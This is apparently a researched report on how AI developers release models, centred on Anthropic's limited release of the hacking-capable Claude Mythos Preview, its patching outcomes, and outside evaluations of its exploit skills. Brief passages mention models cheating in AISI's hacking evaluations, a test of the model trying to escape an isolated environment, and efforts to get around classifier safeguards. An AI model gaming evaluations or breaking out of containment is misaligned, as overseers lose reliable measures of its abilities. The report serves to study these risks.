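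### Many small steps

OpenAI usually defends frequent releases as iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually better models so that society can adapt along the way. This differs from staged release, which widens access to a single model. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "people and our institutions need time to update and adjust", and that firsthand experience had brought more of them into the conversation.

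The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 suggest that public releases change views of AI more than technical reports do. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and politicians began to take advanced AI seriously.

People judge each release against the last one. GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times that of o3, a gain few users would notice when asking everyday questions. Eight gains of that size would multiply the horizon by about 25, which is nearly the full increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Recent gains have also been largest in mathematics and programming, where most people cannot see them. Frequent releases can therefore lead the public to think that little is changing.

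Developers can make the same mistake when they assess danger. In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after concluding that they might "marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. *Obsolete* objects that a series of marginal increases could end with a model that can guide someone through starting a pandemic. OpenAI had used much the same reasoning for the last step of GPT-2's release, but the possible harm is now greater.

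People worried about this gap between perceived and actual progress have proposed four remedies. One is to continue iterative deployment for now, while accepting that it becomes less suitable as models grow more dangerous. Another is to explain the risks through vivid stories, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance has read. A third is to build demonstrations that officials can try, as the nonprofit CivAI does with deepfakes and phishing. The last is to require developers to tell governments when they expect a jump in capabilities.

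The last proposal seems the strongest, because it does not depend on how impressive a launch looks. Stories and demonstrations can correct complacency, but they would not have calmed anyone in January 2025, when people were alarmed because they had misread a number. An easier remedy that would help in both cases is for developers to publish each model's results beside those of the best models from one and two years earlier, using tests on which top scores are still well below the maximum, and to state exactly what any cost figure includes.

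## Claude Mythos Preview: a release limited to defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use) and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar.

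Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by choosing who got access first, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. Anthropic also had a much clearer idea than OpenAI of what the first users should do with their early access.

### Six weeks of private use

Anthropic first used an early version internally on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, according to its *System Card* (2026). The company's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic voluntarily restricted its release. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, did not require the restriction.

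The public learned about the model by accident. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement saying that the model was far ahead of any other in hacking and that defenders would get it first. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was already testing the model with a few customers. This fits its April 7 statement that many Glasswing partners had used the model for several weeks.

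There was some warning before the leak. In February, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in working software.

It is harder to say when governments learned of the model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials but gives no dates. According to the Miami Herald, the company briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities before the limited release. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a call about AI safety, held about a week before the launch, between Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of technology companies. If Mythos Preview came up on the call, Vance and Bessent knew of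 it by about March 31.

Other parts of the government waited longer for briefings. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee got theirs in mid-May, and the technology chiefs of federal agencies got theirs the same month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

### Who got the model, and on what terms

Most of the 11 launch partners were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The others were two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work, such as searching a partner's own code for flaws or attacking its own systems to test them.

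Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits for running its own model were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash for the people who would have to deal with many of the results. The credits could also pay for writing repairs, but someone still had to check them.

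Some partners had asked for confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer's objection that no contract should stop an organization from "warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, regulators and the public.

On June 2 the company admitted about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group covered industries poorly represented in the first one, including power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*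 (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the additions.

### Why defenders should go first

The reasoning comes from how security researchers handle software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch (a repair) if one arrives sooner. The delay gives the maker time to write the patch and users time to install it, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem.

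Anthropic applied this approach to a model that could find thousands of software flaws. It later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the program gave defenders "a window of time" before similar models reached everyone else. The comparison with software flaws fits much better here than it did for GPT-2, because the partners had actual flaws to repair.

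For flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash.

In ordinary disclosure, a researcher can extend a 90-day deadline if the maker needs more time. Anthropic could not extend its deadline, because it depended on when somebody else built a comparable model.

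Defenders also need a head start long enough to get patches onto people's machines after writing them. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was, and many users install updates late. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

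### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reported that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

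Outsiders could not check the total because most of the details were still secret, but public records do show a surge in disclosures. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organizations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the announcement. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's July update covered a record 622 flaws, up from 206 in June. The surge can't all be attributed to Mythos Preview, since OpenAI and Microsoft had both introduced in May their own tools for finding flaws.

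Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22 the model had rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. If the rest were similar, the number of serious flaws would be

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The sample may not have been typical, because Anthropic sent the most serious findings for review first. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, were harder to convince than the reviewers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the grades that Claude and maintainers gave the same findings. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Any count of serious flaws based on Claude's grades is therefore probably much too high, though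 even half that number would be a lot.

### Why patching fell behind

After the model finds a possible flaw, a person has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design and release a patch. Anthropic found that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

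Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has found in open-source software, including some found by other Claude models. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first version of this count in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
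| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. These delays also wasted some of the effort spent checking findings. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

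Companies that repair their own code fixed vulnerabilities faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in about three weeks. The head start therefore helped organizations with paid security staff the most, although the software they sell often contains the same open-source code that volunteers were struggling to fix.

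Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days of the launch, by July 6. It kept part of that promise at the halfway point, on May 22, with an update that gave totals and a few examples. Anthropic called this an initial update, and no fuller report seems to have appeared by the July deadline. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported on July 28 that Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws had not changed since May, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own deadline for publishing details. Anthropic updated the list about a month later.

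The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the missing details "a big problem". Secrecy makes sense while a flaw has no patch, but it is much harder to defend once the disclosure deadline has passed, because Anthropic's whole argument rests on a system with such deadlines.

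### Who was left out

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks and infrastructure, still had no access to the model two weeks after the launch, although Anthropic had briefed it. The National Security Agency was using the model, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's contract. The Commerce Department's CAISI was reportedly testing it. In June, Defense One (2026) cited reports that CISA's access was imminent, and that federal technology leaders had complained that the White House's cyber office had not briefed them adequately on how to use the model.

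The first group also included many large American technology companies. Utilities and hospitals had to wait at least until the June expansion, and most had to wait longer. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering counterparts to organizations without access, including European banks. A developer that limits its model too tightly may therefore drive customers to its rivals.

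Anthropic chose the partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programs give AI companies power over who can defend themselves well, in a field where advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure. At launch, Anthropic suggested an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Instead, the US government took on a larger role, first in expanding the program and later in reviewing applicants.

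The best argument for keeping the list of users short is that each new user is another way to lose control of the model. According to The Slop, a minor news site, Bloomberg reported that members of an online group interested in unreleased models gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. If the report is right, a few people got around the limit before most defenders could apply for access.

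### Opening access in steps

On June 9 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

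Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that no company it knew of had strong enough safeguards yet. By Anthropic's own account, Fable 5's safeguards blocked most work in these fields, harmless or not. Blocking most work is easier than letting defenders through while keeping attackers out, which may explain why Anthropic apparently changed its mind. An organization admitted on June 2 had at most seven days with the model before the general release. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend it.

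To limit what users could get out of the model, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security on August 21. Business customers could have it scan their code and received a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not give it instructions directly. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from direct access, because it lets an attacker steer the model.

On October 6 it replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

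| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Most users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks that test security | 75 |
| Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Individuals have to prove their identity and describe their work. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the Defense tier in two days. Applicants for the Red Team tier need evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members joined automatically.

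The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists reasons for refusal, including a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies, and the risk that a government could force an organization to hand over its access. These are sensible precautions for a hacking tool, but they could exclude defenders in much of the world because of where they work.

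### How long the limit lasted

On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. But within about two months of the Glasswing launch, OpenAI already had a model, GPT-5.5, that matched Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was in use by June 9 at the latest, because Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 included an early tester's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5.

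This doesn't refute the forecast, which was about many companies. It also hurt the defenders' head start less than it might have, because OpenAI restricted access to its strongest hacking tools through its own program. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because the developer cannot control who uses them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind GPT-5.5, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation.

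AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On October 16 Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months. Counting from April 7, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November by AISI's range, or between early October and early November by Epoch's. It might take longer, because both ranges describe a typical gap and Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most.

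The best candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, arrived within both ranges. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released it on October 23 and made its parameters public on November 4. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, but anyone with the parameters and enough computing power can train the model further on such material.

AISI's and Epoch's estimates are based on earlier models, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can match Mythos Preview at hacking. November 4 is therefore the earliest reasonable estimate of when similar hacking ability became available to everyone.

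The lead times depend heavily on whether one counts to that date or to the general release of Fable 5:

| Event in 2026 | Days before Fable 5 (June 9) | Days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters (November 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic begins internal use (February 24) | 105 | 253 |
| The public learns of the model from the leak, with some customers already testing it (March 26) | 75 | 223 |
| Anthropic briefs senior US officials (before April 7) | More than 63 | More than 211 |
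| Anthropic announces the model and Glasswing (April 7) | 63 | 211 |
| About 150 more organizations join (June 2) | 7 | 155 |
| Individuals can apply for Mythos access (October 6) | | 29 |

For hacking, the second column is the better measure if Fable 5's safeguards worked. Testers had not found a general way around them in over 1,000 hours of a public contest, although AISI made progress toward one in a short trial. By that measure, the public had about seven months' notice, and an independent researcher who could get the tool only in October had four weeks to use it.

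Several months is long enough for a well-staffed company to find and repair many flaws, so Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless. Open-source maintainers are in a much worse position. Between May 22 and November 2 they patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. The actual time is probably shorter, because some of those reports are wrong or minor and Anthropic's count misses some patches, but it would have to be less than a sixth as long to fit into the seven months that the limit gave defenders.

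## Was the danger of Mythos Preview exaggerated?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the market because of its own test results. At first, few people outside the company could check those results, and some critics dismissed the restrictions as a publicity move, as others had done with GPT-2. By the summer of 2026, a government institute, a security company and academic researchers had published their own results for the model. These support one half of Anthropic's claim much better than the other.

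### What Anthropic claimed

The boldest claim came from Anthropic's security researchers on launch day. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" if a user told it to. In the system card, Anthropic claimed a "step-change" in both skills, but said only that the model could turn the flaws it found into working attacks "in many cases".

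An attacker has to exploit a flaw as well as find it, while a defender can do a lot just by finding it. Carlini and colleagues described a larger change in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Only a month earlier, they had written that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and have a complete, working attack the next morning.

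More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

### What AISI found

The first detailed outside results came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Those tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether the model could combine skills, AISI used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

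The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10.

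All these networks were easy targets because they had no defenders watching and no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Other outside testers gave an early version of the model the harder task of breaking out of an isolated computer environment with up-to-date software and correct settings. It found no new way to do so, according to Anthropic's summary of the results in the system card.

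### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a noticeably higher or lower rate could easily get the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a small number of attempts, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

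| Model | Company network completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it also completed the industrial simulation, but the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of that. The tie between GPT-5.5 and the first version is equally weak evidence that those two models had the same ability.

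The average number of steps is more informative, because it also counts the progress a model made in attempts that failed.

Testers would need about 80 attempts to measure a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points. AISI estimates that one attempt using the full budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's price was five times as high, so 80 attempts with it would have cost roughly $34,000. A government worried about a model could pay for that many attempts, if it had time to run them.

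### The comparison with GPT-5.5

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and OpenAI restricted access to its strongest hacking tools.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Scores on the index had risen steadily since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap slightly, but the best estimates are about 4 months apart.

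Epoch offers two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. AISI had the same problem with its six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

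Harder tests appeared in May, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two of them. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run arbitrary code. No other model did this with any of the flaws when using the same surrounding software, although one did it with 2 when using its own. ExploitGym uses 898 repaired flaws from a wider range of programs, with some defenses switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 within the two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators think only 60–70% of these flaws allow a full attack, so Mythos Preview succeeded with about a quarter of the usable ones.

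### The Firefox figure

One widely quoted result makes Mythos Preview look better at exploiting bugs than it was. Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had caused in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into a working attack, with five attempts per group. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred.

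Anthropic explains in the system card that almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When the company repeated the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 4.4% of attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes a chart of the results. Opus 4.6's rate of full success fell to about zero. Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts, about the same as before.

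Roughly 72% of the time, Mythos Preview picked one of the two best flaws from a large pile and then used it. Attackers would value that skill, since one good flaw may be all they need. But the figure does not mean that the model could exploit 72% of the flaws it found. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that an attacker would have to get through before taking over someone's computer.

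These objections don't explain Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6, because the older model had the same two flaws available and almost never managed to use them.

### The small models and curl

The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The models were shown only the relevant pieces of code. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder for them. One model worked it out fully, another did so partly, and a third classed the code as robust.

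However, AISLE had already done much of the searching. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and a model that recognizes a flaw in a short extract may never find it in the whole program. Anthropic's researchers also narrowed the search, but they had the model itself rank each program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Fort acknowledges that the test did not show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own, but he argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search, which makes an expensive model less important.

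False alarms were also a problem. After a reader raised the issue, AISLE showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. Recently repaired code may be unusually confusing, but even a tool that wrongly flagged one sound function in ten would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions, and somebody would have to check each one.

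AISLE has a commercial interest in the argument, because its business is a system that uses whichever models work best to find and repair flaws. Even so, its record is better evidence than its test of small models. Fort reports that since mid-2025 the system has found more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects. It found them before Mythos Preview was available.

The sceptics' other main example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and several AI tools had already searched it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had. The result is evidence against a large leap in finding flaws, but it comes from a single project and doesn't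 show whether Mythos Preview missed flaws or curl had very few left to find.

### Better searching or more of it?

Companies that used Mythos Preview did report many more flaws. Epoch found that 21 notable organizations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But those companies could also draw on Anthropic's usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

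Firefox shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it attributed to Mythos Preview. An earlier two-week search with Opus 4.6 found 22, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, but Mozilla had since become much better at running such models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" with part of its wider effort. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Firefox's official security notice credited Claude with only three individually numbered flaws. This may be mostly because Mozilla often groups bugs that its own staff find under a single number.

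A fairer comparison would give both models the same code and the same budget. The security company XBOW came closest, with a team of ten experts. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, XBOW called Mythos Preview "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well as Mythos Preview, or better, for less money.

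A model can find more flaws than another per attempt but fewer per dollar. Suppose Opus 4.6 misses half of the flaws in a program and Mythos Preview misses 42% fewer, or 29% of them. For the price of one Mythos Preview run, a defender could run Opus 4.6 five times. If those runs were independent, all five would miss a given flaw only 0.5^5, or about 3%, of the time.

Real runs are rarely independent, though, and extra runs may not help find the hardest flaws. XBOW found that earlier models produced only false alarms in one part of Chrome, while Mythos Preview found real flaws there. So the stronger model is worth its price for the hardest code, but a cheaper one may be enough for much ordinary code.

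### Which parts of the claim held up

The claim about exploitation held up well. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, and clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the tests hard enough to separate them. The claim of a step-change in finding flaws is less certain. Mythos Preview was very good at finding them, but older models were already good, and nobody has shown a large advantage for the same money. Epoch thinks its main advantages here were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. The better judgment is doubtful, since maintainers gave the top two severity grades to far fewer of the flaws than Claude did. The evidence for the statement about every major operating system and browser still comes largely from Anthropic.

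None of this makes the decision to restrict the model look unreasonable. The sceptics' best argument, that cheap models could already find serious flaws, makes exploitation more worrying. If they are right, the difficulty of writing a working attack was one of the main things protecting unpatched software, and Mythos Preview made writing one much easier. How much damage the model could have done to an organization with good defenses remains unproven, because the published tests barely address it.

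Mythos Preview's lead was also brief. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete AISI's 32-step simulation. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for Project Glasswing, had predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

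### Questions to ask about any launch claim

AISI warns that a later checkpoint of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best AI can do. Tests of an early checkpoint may therefore understate the released model's abilities. Every published score should come with the checkpoint's date and a statement of whether customers get the same checkpoint.

Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. They add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because finding that flaw and several dozen others took a thousand runs, costing almost $20,000 in total. Defenders should plan around the larger figure. Testing on a small budget can also understate what a model can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven earlier models on AISI's simulations, found that each tenfold increase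 in computing added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of leveling off.

Anthropic mostly compared Mythos Preview with its own previous models, which is a good way to measure progress at one company. A hospital or software maker would also want to know how the model compares with the tools that defenders and attackers already have. Curl's experience with several rival scanners is more useful for that than more comparisons between Claude models.

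It also matters who did the testing and what they stood to gain. At launch, contractors working for Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity grade for 89%. The later review of its open-source findings confirmed only 62% of its high and critical ratings. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a reader who relied on the first would have expected too many serious flaws. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on ExploitBench and ExploitGym itself. Cheng and colleagues say that ExploitBench's creators then verified the results, which makes those scores more trustworthy. XBOW and AISLE sell security services, so their conclusions need the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

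Finally, readers should check whether the announcement left out that the testers switched off defenses, that the model failed some tests, or that a result depends on a few easy cases, as the Firefox figure did. They should also ask what counted as a success. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview reached the target 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it did not use the flaw it was supposed to exploit. An attacker would not care, but excluding those cases lowers the score by almost a third. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score should come with an account of how the testers checked for cheating.

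## What developers gain from how they describe a model

Critics called Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview a publicity move. Anthropic did stand to gain from a frightening announcement, although outside tests later supported much of what it said about exploits. Many launches get less scrutiny, and officials often have to react before anyone independent has checked the claims. In those cases, it helps to know what a developer gains by making a model sound stronger or weaker than it is.

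### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Customers pay more for a stronger model, and investors put money into companies they expect to build stronger ones. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, tells policymakers not to believe the hype and warns, as quoted by The Next Web, that technology companies have a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. An impressive launch also helps with hiring, since many researchers want to work on the best models. A company that seems to understand a danger better than anyone else may also get to help write the rules for it.

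Developers also have good reasons to play a model down. If a company writes that its model could help an attacker, a victim's lawyer may later quote the document in court. Officials may delay or restrict a release, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend Fable 5. Public alarm can also hurt developers. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) described growing hostility to AI in the week after the Mythos announcement.

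A developer's warning about its model can serve both safety and sales. If a developer says its model is too good at hacking for general release, officials learn that they should prepare, and security companies learn that the model is worth buying. Axios described selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most capable hacking models while still making money from them.

So a motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true. It matters only if the developer would have given the same warning about a harmless model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the developer would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a warning raises the chance to

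(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the developer would warn about 90% of models of either kind, the chance stays at 20%. The warning is then not evidence that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

### Why an honest seller might reveal everything

Economists have studied the similar problem of a seller who knows more about a product than buyers do. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a merchant with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If he says the box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

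Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misstate them. Neither economist was writing about AI. This report applies their work to AI as an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose a new model is equally likely to be weak, average or strong. Customers would pay $10 a month for a model they knew was weak, $20 for an average one and $30 for a strong one. The developer knows which it is and can prove it.

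1. If developers always stayed silent, customers would pay the average, $20. A developer with a strong model would rather prove it and charge $30.
2. Silence would then mean that a model was weak or average, so customers would pay only $15. A developer with an average model would rather prove that and charge $20.
3. Only weak models would be left, and customers would pay $10 for a model whose developer said nothing.

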